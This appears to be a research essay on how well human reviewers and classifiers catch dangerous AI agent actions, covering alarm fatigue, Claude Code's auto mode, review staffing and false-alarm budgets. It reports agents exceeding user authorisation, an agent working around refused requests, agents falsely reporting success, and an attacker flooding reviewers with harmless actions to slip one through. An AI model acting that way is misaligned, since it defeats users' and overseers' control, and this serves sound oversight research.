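| Habitual answer | Dismiss | Confirm |
| Mistakes | 6 real problems dismissed | 15 false alarms confirmed |
| Correct verdicts | 99.4% | 98.5% |
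| Precision according to the reviewer | 1.4% | 96.5% |

Both reviewers look excellent if their manager counts correct verdicts. Even someone who dismissed all 1,000 alarms in the first queue would score 98%. The reviewers' mistakes also make the poor monitor's measured precision too low and the good monitor's too high. In the first queue, a reviewer might close an alarm about a real intrusion. In the second, the company might pause an agent that did nothing wrong, or a researcher might record a harmless run as misconduct.

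Skimming probably makes this worse. On some trials, Peltier and Becker removed the display after the students had looked at only five points. In the 90% block, the students reported a target in 68% of the displays that had none. They were guessing from how common targets had been, which was sensible given how little they had seen. A reviewer who reads only the first page of a long trajectory may guess about the rest in the same way.

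In alarm review, unlike in these experiments, the monitor often points to the suspicious action, and the reviewer has to decide what it amounts to. Rarity can have the opposite effect on such judgements. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback, and began to include more borderline items as a category became rarer. A reviewer who almost never sees serious misconduct, and never learns how cases turned out, might start confirming minor oversteps. Habitual dismissal is therefore the greater danger when the evidence is hard to find, but loosening standards may matter more when the action is easy to see and the definition is vague.

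### Figures from hospitals and security operations

The usual statistics on alarm fatigue show that workers face huge numbers of alarms, most of which require no action. Readers get many of these figures second-hand, and some no longer mean what they did in the original source.

Conklin and colleagues write that between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms in hospitals are invalid, citing a 2023 paper by Burdick and colleagues. They also cite a 2012 review by Cvach, which reports that intensive-care nurses face up to 350 alarms per bed per day, about one every four minutes. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) cites Cvach and a 2014 study by Drew and colleagues for a different measure, reporting that 74% to 99% of alarms from patient monitors are not actionable. Those can include true alarms, such as one for a real drop in oxygen that corrects itself before the nurse arrives.

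Misro and colleagues do not keep this distinction in their abstract, which gives 74% to 99% as the false-positive rate for the British health service's remote monitoring of patients at home. For remote monitoring itself, they cite a figure of 59.7% from patients with implanted devices. Two of the three researchers work for a company developing software to suppress false alarms.

Clinical decision support software also warns doctors about their decisions, for example when a prescription may interact with another drug. Misro and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues for override rates above 90% in some settings, and a 2019 review by Simpson and Lyndon for rates of non-adherence between 49% and 96%. Only a small fraction of these warnings are clinically appropriate, according to the studies Misro and colleagues cite, so a careful doctor would override most of them.

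Conklin and colleagues report that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% to be false positives. All three figures come from a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software and benefits if customers think their current tools are overwhelming them. If teams cannot deal with two-thirds of their alerts, the 83% also can't be based on checking every alert.

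At five minutes per alert, reviewing 4,484 alerts a day would take about 374 hours, or the full shifts of 47 people. Most teams would leave alerts unopened at that volume, however attentive they were.

Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from a single large security operation, where attacks accounted for about 0.01% of daily alerts. At that rate, an operation receiving 4,484 alerts a day would get roughly one attack-related alert every two days. The 0.01% figure is far below the 17% that the survey implies, but the two don't directly contradict each other, because analysts may not count benign triggers as false positives.

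### Whether false alarms are the main problem

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, note that Kokulu and colleagues, unlike most researchers, found that security practitioners did not see false positives as a primary issue. The practitioners' difficulties came from mismatches within their organisations, such as managers who focused on metrics while analysts cared about whether the tools were usable. If a manager rewards analysts for the number of alerts they close per hour, the analysts have a reason to rush through accurate alerts too, even with a more precise monitor.

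The finding fits the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, in which practitioners complained about false alarms but mostly did not call their tools inadequate. Other studies attribute analyst burnout to workload and weak management support as well as false positives. False alarms probably matter most where each one takes long to check and the team is already short of time, but these interviews and surveys are not enough to rank the causes.

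Thurner and colleagues found a different worry when they interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all with experience of language models. As the practitioners delegated more work to these models, their concern shifted from false positives to the attacks that people miss when they rely on a model too much. The topic didn't always come up unprompted, because the researchers had asked participants to rate five risks that included over-reliance. But the concern is plausible, since a language model that closes most false alarms could relieve analysts of tedious work and also keep them from seeing its mistakes.

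### Evidence for fatigue itself

Low response rates alone can't prove fatigue. A doctor who overrides 90% of warnings may be right to override nearly all of them, and a security team that leaves 67% of its alerts unaddressed may not have time for more. To show fatigue in the narrow sense, researchers would need to find that the same people become less accurate on comparable cases after seeing more alarms, while the alarms' precision and the workload stay constant.

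Evidence of this kind is scarcer than the popularity of the term suggests. Ndichu and colleagues define the loss of accuracy during a shift precisely, but they support it only with analysts' own perceptions, as reported by Alahmadi and colleagues, and similar accounts from practitioners. Tired analysts may well notice when their accuracy falls, but they may also feel less accurate without making more mistakes, or make more mistakes without noticing.

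The clinical figures have a similar gap, because they count alarms and overrides, not injured patients. Conklin and colleagues cite two hospital studies as evidence that responses to real events slowed measurably, which is closer to harm. The US Food and Drug Administration recorded 566 alarm-related deaths between 2005 and 2008, but that count doesn't show how many of the staff involved had become desensitised and how many were busy with another patient or never heard the alarm.

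Wolfe and Van Wert's second experiment shows how easily a change in how often targets appear can look like fatigue. Over 1,000 trials, they made targets gradually more common and then rarer again, in a wave. People's criterion for reporting a target rose and fell with the wave, but their sensitivity didn't. Someone who watched only while targets were becoming rarer would have seen people miss a growing share of them and might have concluded that they were tiring. Yet the same people became more willing to report targets when these were common again, without any rest.

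## How well people catch dangerous actions by AI agents over many reviews

Anthropic has compared how people judge an AI agent's actions early and late in a session, although they were answering approval prompts, not reviewing alarms. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on most subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier built on a language model checks the agent's commands and blocks any it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with records of what users approve and an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

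### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approved 97% of the prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. It also acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts and someone who never read them would approve 100%, so an approval rate isn't a reliable way to tell whether someone is reading the prompts.

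Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. They evidently do read some of what they are asked to approve, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command does. A user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, but has little reason to reject a command that runs the project's tests. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't show how much more attention users pay to plans.

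A survey of 203 developers offers a better comparison because the same people described both kinds of checking (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. The share among the other developers was 67%, so careful code reviewers were hardly more careful about actions. Approving actions this way was more common among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, but they support Anthropic's interpretation better than the 97% figure does.

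People may also approve an agent's requests for reasons other than inattention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the limit.

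The 97% also leaves out commands that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so nobody was reviewing individual commands in those sessions. Many users evidently found the prompts a burden.

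### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

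The company compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands. It reported the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the two kinds of agreement can be calculated from those.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

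The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers would also have been a poor backup for the classifier. They blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked, perhaps because the commands it missed also looked less dangerous to people. Combining both sets of decisions would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

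Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and it doesn't list the commands used in the study. It built the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If most of the commands fell into those categories, the test would have favored the classifier.

The testers also had little at stake, because a command that wipes a disposable test environment destroys nobody's work. Those who thought the study was about their coding also had a reason to keep going. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful in other ways. Still, a developer protecting a real customer database would probably block more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, though the experiment can't show how many more.

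Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked during the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. However, an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, so it wasn't blocking indiscriminately.

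In the earlier tests, auto mode's miss rate also varied greatly with the cases. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificially generated attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left the permitted scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and 70% when counting only those the classifier examined.

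Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. These percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often as manually approved ones, auto mode would have had the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. Users of the two modes may also have been doing different work.

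### How much of the problem is fatigue

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked about 5%. This drop is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, because everyone should have blocked these commands. The classifier's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise, at least for a classifier.

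However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised where in the session the command appeared. If it appeared 30 minutes into every session, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, and they might have blocked only 5% of dangerous commands at any point in the session. Randomly assigning some testers to see the command after five prompts and others after 50 would solve this problem, if few people dropped out before reaching it.

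The post doesn't give the number of testers behind either percentage. If only 40 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, 5% would be two people, and the true rate could be as high as 17%. With 200 testers, the decline would be unlikely to be due to chance. Even a real decline could reflect discounting rather than tiredness.

The decline over a session accounts for only about 4% of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who saw the dangerous command early, about 179 would have blocked it instead of 143, which is 36 fewer misses out of 910. Shorter sessions might have prevented some of those 36, but more than four in five testers approved the command even when it came early.

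People do much better when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66% of them. Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, so people with some coding knowledge can often recognise these when they look for them. Players also denied many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete a folder of easily regenerated build output.

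The game also provides some evidence about whether people get worse as they review more commands. scalex.dev grouped the plays by how many commands the player completed, so early and late results within a group came from the same plays. In every group, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then missed more towards the end. Grouping the plays this way avoids the problem Anthropic had of comparing different people, but the players were also running out of time and may have rushed.

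People don't always get worse over repeated reviews. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects in their second round, after seeing their earlier results. A recent visible failure may also help, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Attention may therefore slip after a single uneventful case, although the numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty.

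### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Oversight improved results in a study of websites designed to trick their visitors. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people each completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of an agent doing eight others. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each site contained one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share the visitor's data or a false claim that stock was running out. Participants approved the agent's actions by letting the recording play, and could object by pausing it or skipping ahead.

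Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. The paper's text reports an improvement with oversight in 14 tasks, but its results show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. In all four ties, everyone avoided the manipulation both alone and with the agent.

Some of the improvement came from the agent. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator had avoided the manipulation by itself in 11 of the 16 tasks. It had stopped to ask the user in the other five, so those five are a better test of what people contribute.

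| Manipulative design | Avoided alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Settings already chosen against the user's interest | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Apparently compulsory registration | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised or made to seem irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

The average for these tasks rose from 33% to 54%, so overseers still failed almost half the time on the cases where their intervention was most needed. Each task had around a dozen people per condition, so the percentages for individual tasks are rough. Overseers often succeeded because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and not necessarily because they recognised the manipulation.

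Oversight also narrowed what people paid attention to. Some looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed misleading claims about other products. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. That difference could be chance, but the interviews support the idea that people watched what the agent did instead of examining the site. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, often missing changes. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

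Tang and colleagues' study shows that a person can stop an agent from doing harm and still have a poor understanding of what was wrong. Someone reviewing an alarm could have the same problem if the monitor highlights one action and the important evidence is elsewhere in the trajectory. The study did not measure fatigue, and eight recordings are far fewer than the prompts in a long coding session.

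### From approval prompts to alarms

The 13.6% figure is probably too pessimistic for specialists reviewing alarms. People answering mostly unfiltered prompts want to finish their own work, and refusing a prompt may stall it. Alarm reviewers' job is to judge the cases a monitor has selected, and they may also have the full trajectory and more time to read it.

In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found no improvement in people's judgments when a model selected the actions they reviewed. People without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. One group of 34 people decided whether to approve each of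 the 18 actions. For another group of 44, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, for people to review.

Showing people only selected requests raised the share that deserved refusal from 39% to 70%. But these people blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for people who saw every request, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They blocked no more even though they spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds instead of eight. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, mostly telling the agent to ask each time, and blocked only about 40%.

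These results don't rule out a benefit from selecting alarms. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause the decline that selection is supposed to prevent. The actions were also more like unrequested favours than clear dangers, so some participants may have knowingly approved actions that went beyond the task because they liked the idea. In daily monitoring, selection could raise the share of real problems from one in thousands to one in three, a much larger change than Yan tested.

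The evidence shown to reviewers may matter more than the number of requests they review. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is legitimate and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to a reviewer who can't see the earlier steps.

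| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more evidence. Linking the relevant steps may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. With better evidence, people took about twice as long to review as they did with a short description, and they became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

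Sending alarms to specialists may help too, but technical knowledge alone isn't enough. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Those participants were trying to complete a task and had no warning to look for an attack, whereas a specialist who opens an alarm knows that something may be wrong.

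In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which makes the user's review more like responding to an alarm. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier has the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-block rate from Anthropic's earlier tests. About 17% of its blocks would then be correct. That is a far higher share of dangerous actions than in an unfiltered stream, but most blocks would still be false alarms. The experiment with 1,053 testers didn't examine how well people judge such cases. The testers approved 800 commands that the classifier would have blocked, but nobody had told them that it would have blocked them.

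Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This can make sense despite the 13.6% figure, because a developer who stops to examine one database change knows what is at stake and has chosen to look. In that respect, reviewing an alarm is more like examining that one change than noticing one bad command among dozens of routine requests.

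## When an alarm is worth a reviewer's time

A reviewer with hundreds of alarms has to choose which ones to examine. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which deals with checking language models' answers when review time is limited, proposes that priority should depend on how likely an error is, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much it matters and how much effort the check takes. The same considerations apply to alarms about agents.

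### A rule for one alarm

Let P be the chance that an alarm is real, s the chance that the reviewer recognises the problem and acts in time, H the harm that timely action averts, and c the cost of the review. The review is worth doing if

P × s × H > c

Dividing both sides by s × H gives the lowest acceptable precision, c / (s × H). The cost c includes the reviewer's time and the attention this alarm takes away from later ones.

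Suppose a review costs $20, made up of $15 for ten minutes of a specialist's time at $90 an hour and $5 for the lost attention. One monitor flags agents that leave rented test servers running, and another flags agents that upload customer data to public websites. With invented figures for the harm, the rule gives very different results for the two monitors.

| | Server left running | Customer data uploaded |
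|---|---|---|
| Harm that timely action averts | $50 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance the reviewer recognises it and acts in time | 80% | 20% |
| Value of reviewing a real alarm | $40 | $200,000 |
| Cost of a review | $20 | $20 |
| Lowest acceptable precision | 50% | 0.01% |

If 2% of each monitor's alarms are real, reviewing a server alarm costs $20 and saves 80 cents on average. Reviewing an alarm about customer data also costs $20 but prevents an average of $4,000 in harm, even though the reviewer is usually too late. Nobody can estimate the harm of a leak precisely, but if it were only $10,000, the review would still be worthwhile because the lowest acceptable precision would be 1%, below the assumed 2%.

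A single precision target for all alarms therefore makes little sense. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity level. A team with such labels could accept many more false alarms among the cases labelled severe.

The chance of acting in time, s, can matter as much as precision. If strangers have already copied the customer data by the time the reviewer opens the alarm, s is close to zero, and even a precision of 100% wouldn't justify the review as a way to prevent the leak. The reviewer might still change the exposed passwords or find out how the leak happened, but those benefits need their own estimate of H.

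When there are more worthwhile alarms than time to review them, the reviewer should compare their expected benefit per minute of review. For example, five alarms that take five minutes each and have an expected benefit of $1,000 each should come before one that takes 30 minutes and has an expected benefit of $4,000, because the five together yield an expected $5,000 in 25 minutes.

The evidence that ranking alarms by review value works better than sorting them by risk is mixed. *Risk Is Not Review Value* compared the two rankings in a test where reviewers could check 20% of a model's answers, and they were nearly tied at reducing people's exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value did better on another measure, but that result depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer could act on. It is probably worth the extra effort only when alarms differ a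 lot in their stakes or in what anyone can do about them.

### Staffing for 300 alarms

If each person can do six hours of careful review a day, the time per alarm determines how many people a team needs to review 300 alarms.

| Time per alarm | Total time | Reviewers if 300 arrive every day | Reviewers if 300 arrive every five-day week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10 hours | 2 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 50 hours | 9 | 2 |
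| 30 minutes | 150 hours | 25 | 5 |

At a precision of 2%, the 300 alarms contain six real problems, so the team spends between 1 hour 40 minutes and 25 hours reviewing alarms for each real problem. At 40%, they contain 120, and the time per real problem falls to between 5 and 75 minutes.

A reviewer can read a summary in two minutes but may need 30 to reconstruct a long trajectory, so shorter reviews will usually miss more. Suppose reviewers recognise 30% of real problems in two minutes and 80% in ten. If six of the 300 alarms are real problems, the ten-minute reviews would find about three more and take another 40 hours, or $3,600 at $90 an hour. The extra time is worth paying for if finding each additional problem averts more than $1,200 of harm. A team could also give every alarm two minutes and spend longer only on those that still look doubtful, but it would then miss problems that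 look harmless in the summary.

These figures assume that alarms can wait for working hours. Keeping one person available around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes at least five people working 40 hours each, even if only one alarm arrives all week. The size of the team may therefore depend more on whether any severe alarms need an answer within minutes than on the total number of alarms.

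### A reviewer whose reliability falls with load

The arithmetic so far treats the 300th alarm like the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens if it isn't. In the model, a person reviews the actions that a monitor sends them before a coding agent can carry them out. The chance that the person stops a dangerous one is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

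Load is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 50, the reviewer catches every real problem up to the 50th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to 60% at the 70th and 20% from the 90th onwards. If real problems were spread evenly among 300 alarms, one reviewer judging them all in a single session would catch about 39% of the problems, while six reviewers judging 50 alarms each would catch them all.

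Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The dangerous actions included disguised deletion commands and attempts to steal passwords, and some of the harmless ones looked alarming. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran without review, and the others went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if the monitor allowed it or the reviewer was overloaded.

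| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending the reviewer every action lets more danger through than sending only some. When Turan left out tiredness and counted only the penalties for the monitor's decisions, reviewing almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. Wrongly allowing an action that should have been blocked counted as 50 times as bad as sending a safe one for review. The result fits the rule for a single alarm, because at 50 to 1 even a 2% chance of serious danger justifies a review, as long as doing one review doesn't make the others worse.

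Attackers can also exploit overload. In another simulation with a capacity of 25, an attacker hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the monitor sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. By 250 harmless actions, the chance of success had levelled off at about 80% under both policies. The simulation assumes that the monitor sends the malicious action for review under either policy, but a monitor that lets more routine actions through would probably also let more attacks through.

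None of these results come from tests of human reviewers. Turan assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect and that reliability then declines, with an assumed slope and floor. Three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky (kappa 0.52). Turan alone labelled the 125 actions. The paper acknowledges these limits and presents its curve as a reason to run a human study.

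Assuming that fresh reviewers are perfect affects the estimated share of dangerous actions that get through more than it affects the best review rate. If fresh reviewers caught 80% of dangerous actions and their performance fell in the same proportion, the best rate for a capacity of 50 would stay at 72%, but the share getting through would rise from 22% to about 38%. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. At that level, choosing the best rate would barely help, because about 87% of dangerous actions would get through instead of 90%.

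The results also depend on the order of review. If the reviewer started with the highest-scoring actions, the extra low-scoring ones would come last and couldn't take attention from the others. In this model, reviewing more would then never let more danger through. Approval prompts can't be queued this way because the agent is waiting for an answer, but alarms about past events often can. The case for holding alarms back is therefore weaker than the case for asking fewer approval questions.

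### Experts who tire or have limited time

Turan took the idea of a reviewer who tires from research on learning to defer, in which a system decides case by case whether a model or a human expert should answer. Most of that research assumed that the expert's accuracy never changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption with a system called FALCON. The paper's simulated expert warms up, reaches a peak and then tires along an S-shaped curve. On one set of 200 images, the expert began at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 80% to 100% within the first 20 cases, and eventually fell towards 40% to 50%.

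Only cases sent to the expert add to the workload, so FALCON has to account for how sending an easy case now affects the hard ones that come later. It learns by trial and error to get the most answers right while keeping the expert's share of the work within set limits. Zhang and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy averaged over different divisions of work between the model and the expert. FALCON beat the best alternative by 0.9 to 3.0 points on four sets of images. When the methods could train on the expert's own pattern of tiring, its lead was 5.0 points with an expert who tired rapidly but only 0.8 with one who hardly tired.

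The experts in these tests were simulated, but Zhang and colleagues also used a curve from real readers of mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. This decline is far gentler than Turan's, so more alarms are worth reviewing. Suppose ten equally harmful real problems are still to come. In Turan's model, one extra review beyond the reviewer's capacity lowers the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, a total loss of 0.2 catches. At a reliability of 0.6, an alarm would need a one-in-three chance of being real to justify that loss. With the mammogram readers' average decline of 0.12 percentage points per reading, the loss is 0.012 catches, and a chance of about 2% is enough. A team that doesn't know how quickly its own reviewers decline can't usefully estimate the attention part of c.

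A later system, described in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), doesn't assume any particular accuracy curve. It uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether to send them the next case. Unlike a system that assumes a steady decline, it can adjust when an expert's accuracy recovers after lunch. But somebody has to find out whether the expert was right, and reviewers of agent alarms often never learn that. The experts in these tests were also simulated, though some of their accuracy curves came from real people labelling images.

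Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, meaning they raised more false alarms. In Turan's model, a tired reviewer makes only the opposite mistake, approving something dangerous. If tired reviewers of agents also confirm more false alarms, overload would lead them to pause harmless work as well.

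Reviewers have limited time even when they aren't tired. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe DeCCaF, a system that divides fraud alerts among analysts who can each handle a fixed number. It estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given alert correctly, gives more weight to costly errors, and assigns a whole batch at once. Assigning alerts one at a time, always to the best analyst, would use up that analyst's time on cases that others could have handled.

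Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank-account applications with nine simulated analysts and a classifier. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and did significantly better than the main competing method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost very little, it did no better than random assignment. The simulated analysts did not tire or become less careful as they reviewed more alerts. Alves and colleagues warn that such a system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose record would then look worse, and suggest assigning some alerts at random to keep evaluations fair.

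### Setting a false-alarm budget in advance

A team can also limit reviewers' workload by deciding in advance how many false alarms it will accept from a monitor. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) did this in *CURA* for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent fully completed 290 of 361 tasks, but in 64 of the 71 failures it ended by reporting success.

CURA watches for signs of trouble such as unexpected screens, heavy use of text, and phrases like "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning. It combines them into a score S for each step and keeps a running total W:

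W = max(0, previous W + S − 0.5)

An isolated odd step soon fades from the total, W, but a long run of them pushes W past the threshold and raises an alarm.

Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold using only successful runs, on which any alarm is false. They fitted the monitor to some of these runs and set others aside for calibration. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it step by step while a statistical test showed that the false-alarm rate was within the budget. This method gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate will stay within the budget on similar runs. It needs no examples of failure, which is a great advantage when failures are rare, but it gives no guarantee about how many failures the monitor will catch.

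With a budget of 10%, CURA caught 41% of failures in tests on new successful runs, while simpler alarms based on the length of the run or the amount of text caught 34%, a difference of about five failures out of 71. At a 20% budget, it caught 56%, compared with 47% for the better of the simple alarms. At 5%, it did no better than the alarm based on the amount of text. CURA did best on failures in which the agent struggled for a long time across several programs. It missed every failure in the media-player and document tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently with the wrong result.

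Kumar and colleagues then reran 70 of the failed tasks with the threshold from the 20% budget. When an alarm sounded, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, could correct the agent or make it plan again. The alarm sounded in 38 reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Having Opus 5 plan every task from the start also led to 23 successes, but the alarms brought it in on only about half the tasks. Kumar and colleagues note that ordinary variation between reruns could account for 13 successes under either method. No person reviewed these alarms, so the results don't show how well a human reviewer would have done.

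False alarms reduced the gain. The same threshold flagged 46 runs that had originally succeeded, and eight of those tasks failed when the researchers reran them with the stronger model on call. The net improvement was 15 tasks, from 290 to 305.

A false-alarm limit of 10% would be far too high for most queues of alarms about misconduct. If agents complete 100,000 harmless runs and the team can review 300 alarms a day, the false-alarm rate has to stay below 0.3%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 independent harmless runs with no false alarms. The team would have to repeat the calibration whenever the agent changed, since CURA's false-alarm rate tripled when a stronger model took over the planning.

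### Responses that cost more than doing nothing

Acting on an alarm also has drawbacks. Kumar and colleagues simply stopped the agent at each alarm, using a threshold that gave about 10% false alarms. The agent generated 28% less text, but the share of tasks it fully completed fell from 80% to 72%. The cost figures in *RESCUE*, which come from simulated robot arms, show why acting on a monitor's alarms may not be worthwhile even when the monitor detects failures well.

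One of the monitors raised an alarm when the robot arm hadn't moved far for a while. It caught 87.9% of failures, and the response was to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. About 14% of attempts failed, and a failed attempt timed out after 220 steps. The alarm came at step 133 on average, so a correct alarm saved 87 steps. The researchers treated a typical successful attempt of 97 steps as equivalent to a tenth of a reset, so 87 steps equalled about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because it threw away an attempt that would have succeeded and required a new one. One false alarm therefore cancelled the benefit of about 14 correct ones.

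At that ratio, acting on the monitor's alarms would break even only if it raised false alarms on no more than 1.01% of successful attempts, but it raised them on 7.25%. About 67% of its alarms were real, which is probably better than many security teams see, but breaking even required about 93%. Acting on the alarms added the equivalent of 0.08 resets to the work per completed task. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less to break even.

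A gentler response to alarms, in which the robot let go, backed off and tried again, cut the extra cost by a factor of between 3 and 13 across the monitors tested, but no monitor clearly saved more than it cost. One monitor saved money in some tests where failures were more common, including one in which 34% of attempts failed. The result also depends on the consequences of failure. Every failure in the simulation was a timeout, so stopping early saved only time. If a failing robot could injure someone, each correct alarm would be worth far more than 0.09 resets.

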